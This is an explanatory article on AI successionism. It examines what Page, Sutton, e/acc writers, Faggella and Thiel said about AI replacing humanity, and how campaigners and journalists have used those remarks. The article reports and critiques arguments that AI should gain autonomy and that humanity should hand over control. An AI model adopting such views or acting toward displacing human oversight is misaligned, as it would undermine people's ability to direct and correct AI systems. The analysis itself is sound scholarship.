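# How AI safety campaigners use technologists' remarks about AI replacing humanity

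## What is AI successionism, and who argues against it?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. Its supporters usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some expect such systems to become morally better than people, and conclude that humanity has no special claim to remain in charge.

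Opponents of AI successionism quote, among others, Google co-founder Larry Page, computer scientist Richard Sutton, and writers in effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that since 2022 has wanted AI and technology to advance as fast as possible. Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism, which means giving beings greater moral weight merely because of their species. Campaigners who want governments to pause or strictly regulate AI development cite such remarks as evidence that the industry cannot govern itself.

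The Gray Area, a podcast from the news site Vox, describes AI successionism as a growing movement that sees AI as humanity's rightful successor. The Vox writer Sigal Samuel gives a stricter definition, which the philosopher Émile Torres quotes at length in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Samuel's successionists think it wrong to hold the machines down, or even to align them with human values, and they would hand over the world even if that meant human extinction. Someone merely indifferent to being replaced falls outside Samuel's definition, though the broader sense of the word includes them.

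In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit observes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, then move to the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody intervenes are good. Kulveit considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but allows that a wiser and more capable humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. Someone could hold that view and still campaign for a pause in AI development now.

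### Four attitudes to replacement

Four different attitudes tend to travel under one name. An invented sentence for each makes the differences plain:

- Predicting: "AI will probably run the world by the end of the century, and that frightens me."
- Accepting: "If AI took our place, I would not think of it as a tragedy."
- Welcoming: "The universe will be a better place once AI has succeeded us."
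- Pursuing: "I am building this system so that it can take over from humanity."

Predicting that AI will replace humanity does not make someone a successionist. Many of the people who most want to stop superintelligence are also the most convinced that it would replace us. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls their position the "extinction doctrine": humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI, and the likely result is extinction or permanent disempowerment. A campaigner and a successionist can therefore make the same forecast in the same words, so a quotation of the forecast alone does not show which of them said it.

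Acceptance is harder to identify because it is easy to confuse with resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule over people permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. He saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he did not believe anyone could now prevent it. He clearly predicted this outcome without welcoming it. Whether he accepted it depends on whether he thought it tolerable in itself or only less terrible than everyone dying.

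Someone pursues humanity's displacement only if they are trying to bring it about. An engineer who builds powerful AI to cure diseases or get rich, while believing that it might displace humanity, is risking other people's future. That may be reckless and may deserve a legal response, but it is not pursuing displacement.

Journalism about the subject can shift within a few lines from describing people who welcome an outcome to describing people who only accept it. Frank Landymore's Futurism article *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reported on a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price described a camp of "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline attributes a hope to these figures, but the opening paragraph makes the weaker claim that some of them are "pretty okay with" humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. The opening also groups these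 three outcomes together, although a person might tolerate one and be horrified by another.

### What replacement could consist of

"Replacement" can refer to at least four outcomes, which differ in who survives and who makes the decisions.

| Outcome | What happens to biological humans | Who directs the future |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by force or neglect | AI kills them, or destroys what they need to live | AI |
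| Peaceful dying out | Their numbers dwindle without violence | AI, increasingly |
| Merger with machines | Some or all become part machine, or digital minds | Beings descended from humans |
| Handover of authority | They survive, perhaps in comfort | AI |

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) uses two stories to show how much his answer depends on the details. In the happy one, humans and AIs live together for a while, some people become cyborgs, and the cyborgs and AIs settle the galaxy with their own art, politics and philosophy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the grim one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no consciousness. Machines inherit the galaxy in both. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force, and he cares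 whether they are conscious, are distinct individuals and have anything like art or curiosity. He also thinks that AIs he could comfortably cede the future to will not appear by default. Quoting him as simply for or against succession would misrepresent him.

Some technologists hope that merging with machines would spare people the choice between ruling and disappearing. Alexander doubts it, citing chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Now the human partner adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking go the same way, a human-machine hybrid would have a brief advantage and then fall behind pure AI. Chess is a narrow analogy, since it has fixed rules and one measure of success, and people might merge with machines for reasons other than winning. But the example shows why merger may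 not be a stable alternative to displacement.

Handover, the transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems, need not involve human extinction. Teslo describes a version that she says is common among people who work on AI in San Francisco, in which humanity survives, satisfies itself that a superintelligent AI is benevolent, and lets that AI direct its future. Supporters of this plan want people to survive and live well, so it would be false to say they want extinction, even if one thinks, as Teslo does, that their utopia looks more like a dystopia.

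Handover could also happen without anyone having planned it. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026) imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. OpenAI published the essay with a note that the views were Ball's own. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control, and so do their competitors. If this happened across the economy, it would end what Ball calls human primacy. Ball does not claim to know whether people would then prosper or lose the power to shape events.

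A definition of control helps show what people would lose in a handover. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people fed and entertained by a kindly AI could get much of what they want and still lack control, because they would no longer choose their goals. The paper also distinguishes levels of control, and losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, letting software plan delivery routes is not a handover of humanity's future so long as people can still decide what the deliveries are for and can change their minds.

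### Transhumanism and ordinary optimism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing or brain capacity. Transhumanists usually want people to benefit and carry on, however altered, whereas successionists are content for separate beings to carry on instead. According to Torres, transhumanists want their posthuman successors to be "extensions of us", while successionists would build autonomous machines that displace us like an invasive species on an island.

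Torres nevertheless thinks the contrast matters less than it seems, and so considers the word "successionism" misleading. It draws attention to a few people who favour machines over humans and away from the many who want to become more than human. Torres distinguishes the "replacement view" that posthumans should supplant our species from the "coexistence view" that both should live on, and argues that coexistence is implausible. In Torres's view, vastly superior beings would have no use for biological people, who would consume resources those beings could use for other purposes, so our species would soon disappear.

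This argument may be right about where transhumanism leads, but it is weaker as evidence of what transhumanists want. Torres says that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. In terms of the four attitudes, Torres makes the prediction, and the people Torres criticizes can be said to accept the result only if they share that prediction.

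Ordinary optimism about AI is even further from successionism. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes "AI boosters", including the investor Marc Andreessen, who expect an age of radical abundance and worry that regulation will stifle the technology before it arrives. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Kulveit includes that passage among the raw materials of successionism because it celebrates conquest and power. The passage does celebrate conquest, but the conquerors are human.

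OpenAI recently combined optimism about AI with an outright rejection of succession. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. NDTV Profit (2026) dates the statement to 30 November 2026 in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. A company's statement doesn't prove how it will behave, but this one does show that enthusiasm for building AI doesn't imply approval of being replaced by it.

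Some arguments fall between the two. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Five speakers argued that AI would help humanity survive threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Four argued that machines could carry life and a human legacy beyond Earth. In one version of the argument, AI-led missions would place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, so that something of humanity would last even if people on Earth did not. This is ordinary optimism if the capsule is meant as insurance, and it starts to resemble successionism only if the speaker thinks the capsule would make up for the loss of those people.

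### Who cites the remarks, and what they want from governments

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a voluntary six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, or else a government moratorium, as the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) recounts in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

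PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public can control them democratically. ControlAI, a London campaign group, lobbies legislators to ban the development of superintelligence and put binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

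The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz connects the fear of replacement to these demands in *Being Against Handoverism*. He argues that every plan he knows of for a world with superintelligence either ends in handover or is at least as bad, so the only real alternative is not to build it. When companies replied in late 2026 that they also opposed handover, Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." OpenAI and PauseAI could thus agree that AI should not succeed humanity and still disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

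Journalists make no common demand of governments. Some report the remarks, and others argue about what they mean. In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Liz Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology, their beliefs about humanity's ultimate future, is shaping AI behind closed doors. Torres urges other journalists to look beyond successionism to the wider set of beliefs around it.

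Critics on the left more often start from concerns about power and work. The people whom *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) describes as "AI populists" see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense. In the United States, they have mostly expressed their anger through protests and votes against data centres. Labour unions ask for legal protections. For example, SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, has lobbied for legislation that would require performers' consent to digital replicas of themselves.

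Religious critics tend to object that human dignity does not depend on superior intelligence, so it cannot pass to a cleverer machine. Pope Francis, in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, urged countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. Several Christian and interfaith bodies, along with unions, progressive organisations and all three campaign groups above, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which its organisers describe as a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Groups that endorsed it do not necessarily quote Page or Sutton or want a pause.

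### Four tests for the argument

Whether campaigners should quote successionists is really four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

An accurate account of a remark correctly reports whether the person said it, in what setting, what outcome they described, and what attitude they expressed toward it. A second-hand report of a remark at a party needs more caution than a signed essay.

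A campaigner might quote a remark accurately but still unfairly by nutpicking, which means presenting an opposing side's most extreme members as typical. A short extract may also be unfair if it leaves out conditions the speaker attached.

Even if such remarks are genuine and typical, they bear more directly on whether to trust companies to regulate themselves than on whether superintelligence would escape control. How dangerous an AI system is does not depend on its maker's opinion of humanity. A developer who loves people can still build something uncontrollable, and a convinced successionist may have no influence over any laboratory.

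Only evidence from audiences can show whether a message persuades them. A misleading quotation might persuade thousands of people who would find an accurate and relevant one too strange to believe.

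## What did Page, Sutton and the e/acc writers actually say?

Richard Sutton and the founders of e/acc set out their views in recorded interviews and published posts. The public knows Larry Page's view of AI replacing humanity only from other people's accounts of private conversations, mainly one argument with Elon Musk at a party. Those accounts differ on the year, the wording and how far Page went.

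### Larry Page

The physicist Max Tegmark attended the party, which Musk and his then wife gave in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, and described it in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). After cocktails, Page and Musk began debating the future of AI, and they continued into the small hours as a growing circle of guests listened. In Tegmark's summary, Page defended digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos. He argued that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. His main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay this or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times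 Page accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon instead of carbon.

Tegmark was not neutral, since he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute the year before and Musk had attended its conference that January. But Tegmark writes about Page with affection and counts Page's "digital utopianism" among three schools of thought that deserve to be taken seriously, so he had little reason to make Page sound worse than he was. Still, the label and the summary are Tegmark's, and he wrote them from memory. In his account, Page welcomes the rise of digital life but never claims that people should die out or that it would not matter if they did.

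*Ego, fear and money*, a 2023 New York Times article by four reporters (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), drew on more than 80 interviews, two of them with people who had been at the party. The reporters agree with Tegmark on the month and year, and say that Musk was celebrating his 44th birthday. They also report two remarks that Tegmark leaves out. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page's two predictions fit together awkwardly, because people who merge with the machines would be among the competitors, but anyone who does not merge would presumably lose. The reporters do not name the two guests, and one of them could be Tegmark, so the article may not independently confirm his account.

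Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives a different date in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, placing the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. In his account, Musk warned that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light. Page thought this sentimental, and asked why a machine's consciousness would not be just as valuable. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Page's remarks here come closer to accepting replacement than anything in Tegmark's book, but his question is about machines that surpass people, and Isaacson does not report him discussing machines that kill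 them. Isaacson interviewed Musk at length and gives him the best lines, which suggests that the story came mainly from Musk.

If the argument happened in 2013, it came before Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and helps to explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If it happened in 2015, it came after the sale and shortly before the dinner that led to the founding of OpenAI. The evidence favours 2015, because Tegmark gives the exact day and the Times reporters agree with him. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk also gave 2015 when he testified about the conversation. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal essay on that theme, gives a third date, 2017. Tegmark's book came out that year, and somebody probably confused the two. The men may also have had the same quarrel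 more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively during late-night talks at Page's house.

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson about long talks at Page's home in Palo Alto. Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* reports him saying that Page wanted "a digital god" as soon as possible. Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) gives more of the exchange. Musk said he had asked how Page would "make sure humanity's okay here", that Page had replied by calling him a speciesist, and that he had answered, "I'm fully a speciesist." He discussed the conversation again in a July 2024 interview with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, which Faithwire (2024) covered.

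On 28 April 2026 Musk told the story under oath for the first time, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives the fullest wording. Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said it would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". He said that when he called this insane, Page called him a speciesist. Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'."

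This is the most damaging remark anyone has attributed to Page, because it has him accepting extinction itself. Tegmark, the Times reporters and Isaacson report nothing like it. Musk was under oath, which gave him a strong reason not to invent it, and he may have remembered a sentence that others missed. But he was describing a conversation from eleven years earlier, and the story supported his case that he had founded OpenAI as a charitable counterweight to Google. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* warns that everything Musk said served his lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk acknowledged on the stand that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit.

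Fortune (2023) traces the end of Musk's friendship with Page to Musk's recruitment of Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after that. Their quarrel over speciesism was probably not the only thing that drove them apart.

Page had not commented on any version of the story by the time of the trial. At a TED event, he praised Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called it "a worthy goal". He was talking about rockets, not AI, but the remark is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to human survival.

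The best evidence of Page's attitude is Tegmark's account, in which Page welcomes digital life as the next step in evolution. Musk is the only source for the claim that Page would accept human extinction. Nobody has produced evidence that Page bought DeepMind, or did anything else at Google, to displace humanity.

### Richard Sutton

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He has spoken about succession for more than a decade. Tegmark writes that Sutton gave "a passionate defense of digital utopianism" at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which was closed to journalists. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a University of Toronto event in 2023 that it may be desirable,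 and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. The same year, Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession", in which he urged people to embrace and prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

He laid out his reasoning most fully in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
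2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He argues that only a worldwide authority or agreement could stop research at every laboratory, and that humanity has neither. He therefore expects research to continue until it produces superintelligence, and superior intelligence to bring superior power.

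The claim about world politics describes the present, but Sutton's conclusion holds only if the claim stays true for as long as anyone might build superintelligence. PauseAI's proposed treaty is an attempt to make it false. Governments that agreed on little else have signed treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, so they can restrict a technology without first agreeing on how to run the world. Sutton could reply that those treaties have been broken, and that a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one country or company defied it.

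His last step faces a different objection. Among people, the most intelligent do not usually hold the most power, and a machine with no goals of its own would gather resources only for whoever directed it. Sutton could answer that the gap between superintelligence and people would be far greater than any gap between people, and that he is talking about the very long run. But his argument would then also need premises about what such systems would want and who could direct them, which he did not give Patel.

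Sutton's conclusion also covers two futures, one with AI in charge and the other with "AI-enabled, augmented humans" in charge. A campaigner who reports only that Sutton thinks AI will inevitably replace humanity leaves out the second, which many transhumanists would regard as a success for humanity.

Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good, and Sutton told Patel that the possibilities include "less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He still encourages people to think positively about succession, and he gave Patel two reasons. Understanding intelligence would fulfil an ambition that people have had for thousands of years, and it would begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Sutton describes people, animals and plants as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence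 is. He argues that designed minds would be different because their makers would understand them and could change them, and because the designed minds could design others. He developed the idea in his 2025 talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition, and can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

Patel did not find kinship reassuring. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He also worried about entities that "we don't fully understand" gaining so much power so fast. This second worry directly challenges Sutton's picture of an age of design. If engineers can build powerful systems before they understand them, those systems lack the feature that Sutton uses to distinguish design from replication, which is that the makers understand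 what they make.

Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that he would want to know what kind of change this was before agreeing to it. Sutton accepted that people should try to make the future good, but warned against a "feeling of entitlement" among those who were here first. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do for their children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on.

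Sutton then set a condition that short quotations are likely to omit. He said that if there is change, people should want it to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he called this a very important point. The condition rules out conquest by machines and any takeover that most people opposed. It is in tension with his claim that succession is inevitable, because consent means little if people cannot refuse. He did not explain how people who wanted no part in succession could opt out.

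In terms of the four attitudes, Sutton predicts succession and welcomes it, provided that people are not forced into it. There is less evidence that he pursues it. In 2026 he co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but someone with no interest in succession could share that aim. Sutton does not accept that such work is dangerous in the way safety advocates believe. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that people and organisations that benefit from fear of AI were exaggerating and stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

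### The e/acc writers

Writing under pseudonyms, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the basis of effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July. They describe the text as quickly put together and credit an earlier post by a writer called Swarthy as the original. They argue from physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and turn it into entropy, or disorder. In their account, life, evolution and intelligence are increasingly effective ways of doing this, and capitalism is another, because markets direct resources to the organisations that use them best. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

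The passage about replacement comes near the end. They write that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of minds and living things, and they think this sets it apart from transhumanism. The substrate is the physical material a mind runs on, such as brain cells or computer chips. On its own, this sentence expresses only indifference to what future minds are made of. The next sentence goes further, but only on behalf of "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", who consider themselves post-humanists. They believe consciousness must move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars, and that working directly on technology to bring this about is one of the best ways to advance civilisation.

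Within a few lines, the authors accept a non-biological future, welcome it and then recommend that people pursue it. They recommend transferring intelligence to another material, which could mean uploading human minds, merging with machines or building entirely separate AIs. They do not call for human extinction, but they give people no special claim to survive. They also dismiss the idea of transhumanism as the only moral path as "awfully anthropocentric", comparing it to the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth.

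The step from physics to ethics is the weakest part of the case, because even if the universe tends towards something, that gives nobody a reason to help it along. A reader made this point in a comment beneath the post by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe favours recycling the nutrients in her body. Beff and his co-author also argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been afraid of new species branching off from it. This may give humans a reason to be glad that their ancestors did not stop evolution, but it gives them no reason, as the ancestors in this case, to be glad about being replaced.

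A common worry is that AI successors might be intelligent without being conscious. The e/acc writers argue that evolution would favour conscious intelligence, so unconscious "zombie" forms would lose out. Scott Alexander doubts this in *Should The Future Be Human?*, because consciousness may arise in only a small fraction of the useful ways of processing information. If he is right, the consciousness that Beff Jezos wants to spread to the stars could disappear along the way.

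Alexander, citing a Business Insider article, quotes a harsher sentence from an e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Someone with no allegiance to cells and proteins could still care a great deal about people, who might one day live in another form. Caring about people is much harder to reconcile with having no affinity for humans or for the structure of their minds. Attributing the website's sentence to Beff Jezos and bayeslord therefore gives them a harsher position than the one in their founding post.

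Beff Jezos is the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon, as Hsu notes in introducing an interview with him. Verdon founded Extropic, which is developing hardware for generative AI based on thermodynamics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that the company raised $14.1 million. Its announcement promises "the ultimate substrate for generative AI", which echoes the founding post, but it describes a new kind of computing and does not mention replacing anyone.

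Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints", but Andreessen does not share their indifference to who ends up in charge. Admiration for e/acc is therefore not enough to establish a person's view of replacement.

### Daniel Faggella and Peter Thiel

Daniel Faggella makes the most deliberate case for a successor. He argues for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should be willing to give way to it. He has organised symposia on the idea, including one in San Francisco in June 2025, and hosts a podcast called The Trajectory. According to the podcast's description, he asks leading figures in technology and policy "what's after man" and how to "define and create a worthy successor". Faggella openly wants to pursue succession, but only by a worthy AI, so he would oppose handing the future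 to one that fell short. He presents his Worthy Successor series as an exploration of futures that humanity should avoid as well as those it should seek.

Sutton was the guest on that series' second episode, which Faggella titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The title matches Sutton's argument to Patel that people have little control over the long-term future. Appearing on the podcast does not make someone a successionist. Its other guests have included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is now one of the most prominent people warning about its dangers.

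Peter Thiel, an investor who provided some of DeepMind's first funding, is on record mainly for a pause in a 2025 interview. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for long enough that Douthat remarked on it, and said that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, then talked about transhumanism and his wish for people to be able to transform their bodies radically. This shows at most that he found the question harder than Douthat expected, perhaps because he was unsure whether radically altered people would still count as the human race. Oligarch Watch, in *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, nevertheless names him alongside Page as part of a "misanthropic drift".

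The table sets out each remark with its source and the attitude it expresses.

| Speaker | Source | First- or second-hand | Attitude | Later clarification or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Tegmark, on a party in July 2015 | Second-hand, from an eyewitness | Welcoming | Page had not commented by April 2026 |
| Page | Metz and colleagues, on the same party | Second-hand, drawing on two guests | Welcoming, and predicting merger | As above |
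| Page | Isaacson, who dates the argument to 2013 | Second-hand, probably from Musk | Accepting | As above |
| Page | Musk's testimony in 2026, in Aaj TV | Second-hand, under oath, from a party to the lawsuit | Accepting, even of extinction | As above |
| Sutton | "AI Succession" talk, 2023 | First-hand | Predicting and welcoming | In 2025 he said that change should be voluntary |
| Sutton | Interview with Patel, 2025 | First-hand | Predicting and welcoming | Outcomes may be bad, and augmented humans may be the successors |
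| Beff Jezos and bayeslord | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, 2022 | First-hand | Accepting, welcoming and pursuing a non-biological future | Only "parts of e/acc" are post-humanist |
| e/acc website | Business Insider, in *Should The Future Be Human?* | Quoted second-hand | Accepting | None attached to the quotation |
| Andreessen | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, 2023 | First-hand | None of the four | People remain the masters of technology |
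| Faggella | Podcast description and series | First-hand | Welcoming and pursuing | Only if the successor is worthy |
| Thiel | Interview with Douthat, 2025 | First-hand | None of the four | Said moments later that the human race should survive |

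## How have campaigners and journalists used these remarks?

Journalists and independent writers have made the most visible use of these remarks, mostly to show that some people in AI would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Few have used a quotation to argue for a particular law. Musk told the Page story to explain why he helped found a rival laboratory. Yoshua Bengio made the most specific legal demand, telling a journalist that governments should criminalize some kinds of AI development.

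A quotation can do four jobs in this debate, and each needs different evidence:

- Showing motive: the writer wants readers to believe that someone builds AI because they want it to replace people. The speaker must have some part in building or funding AI, and must want replacement as well as expect it.
- Rebutting "nobody wants this": some people dismiss the fear of replacement because they think no sane person would wish for it. One genuine example is enough to answer them, even if the speaker has no power.
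- Discrediting self-regulation: the writer argues that companies cannot police themselves. The speaker's opinions must be able to influence what a company does.
- Rallying supporters: the writer wants people who already worry about AI to become angry enough to act. Any shocking remark can do this, whether or not many people agree with it.

### Musk's reason for founding OpenAI

Musk has relied on Page's remarks longer than anyone else, and repeated them under oath in his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. In his version, the head of Google did not care whether humanity survived, so somebody had to create a counterweight. The story shows motive and discredits self-regulation, because Page had the power to act on his opinions. But Musk's remedy was to create another laboratory. Pause advocates think competition between laboratories is part of the danger, so they could accept all of his story and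 still reject his remedy.

### Lovely and Torres

Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin's winter issue on AI, opens with Page and Sutton. Lovely wrote that Page "thinks" superintelligent AI is the next step in evolution, and that he has "reportedly" dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as speciesist and sentimental. Lovely marked only the second claim as secondhand, although both came from other people's accounts of what Page had said.

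Lovely had better evidence in Sutton's case. He quoted a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined that AI had killed everyone and asked whether it was "so bad" that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Lovely also interviewed Sutton, who told him "biological extinction, that's not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". That answer goes further than anything Sutton told Patel in 2025, and he gave it to Lovely on the record.

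Lovely then put the two men's views to Bengio, who accused them of "playing dice with humanity's future" and said, "I personally think this should be criminalized." When Lovely asked what he wanted to outlaw, Bengio said he meant efforts to build AI systems that could overpower people and were designed to have their own interests. Such a law would apply to anyone building these systems, whatever their views on succession, and Sutton could still give talks about it.

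Lovely also connected Sutton's opinions to the industry by telling readers that Sutton had joined Keen AGI, a start-up that the video-game programmer John Carmack founded to build AI at least as capable as people at almost any intellectual task. This matters if the aim is to show motive, since a professor with no laboratory could not act on his opinions.

Elsewhere in the article, Lovely cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The survey is evidence of what researchers predict, and perhaps that some of them are reckless, but not that they would welcome the result.

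Lovely's case is mostly about money. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin* he says he spent five months on the article and drew on interviews and written conversations with three dozen people. He concludes that the important divide is between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more human. He wanted the left to take part in AI policy instead of leaving it to "unelected techno-capitalists". The quotations gave him a striking opening, but his argument would apply equally to a company that cared only about profit.

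Émile Torres used Peter Thiel's pause in a similar way. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quoted the exchange with Douthat, including Thiel's eventual "Yes" to human survival. Torres then compared Thiel's wish for people to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies with twentieth-century eugenics, which pursued its aims within the human species. Torres wanted to expose what the article calls an antihumanist project so that readers could combat it. The comparison rests on what Thiel said after the pause, so it does not depend on believing that he secretly meant "no".

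### How a niche view became a secret hope

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published David A. Price's essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics". Price had thought AI leaders were either optimists, who believed they could easily align AI with human interests, or "doomers", who wanted a time-out before AI exterminated everyone. Then he came across people who asked why human extinction would be so bad.

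He asked Sutton whether Sutton would be at peace with it if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If it were "really true that we were holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK". He also compared AIs to children, and asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing.

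Price asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but did not speak for the company, how common such opinions were. Lanier said they came up regularly when AI researchers met at dinners and parties. He described a feeling among them that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "mind virus", and that humanity should "get out of the way". He thought that few people believed this, but that those who did held very influential positions. Price likewise called it "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers.

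Slashdot then published long extracts from the essay on 5 October, including the sentence about a niche position. Frank Landymore wrote a shorter account for Futurism under a much stronger headline.

| Version | Who holds the view | Their attitude | What happens to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's essay | A niche that includes top industry figures | "Untroubled" | AIs might eventually push it aside |
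| Slashdot's headline | "Cheerful apocalyptics" | "Unconcerned" | AI defeats it |
| Landymore's opening | "Some of" the people leading the AI industry | "Pretty okay with" it | Subjugated, replaced or wiped out |
| Futurism's headline | "Top AI industry figures" | "Secretly hoping" | AI wipes it out |

Futurism's headline changed the attitude expressed in the remarks the most, from accepting an outcome to wanting it. None of the people named in Landymore's article hopes that AI will wipe out humankind. Sutton attached a condition, Page (according to Tegmark) defended digital life, and Daniel Faggella wanted a worthy successor. The unnamed researchers Lanier describes come closest, since he says they think humanity should get out of the way.

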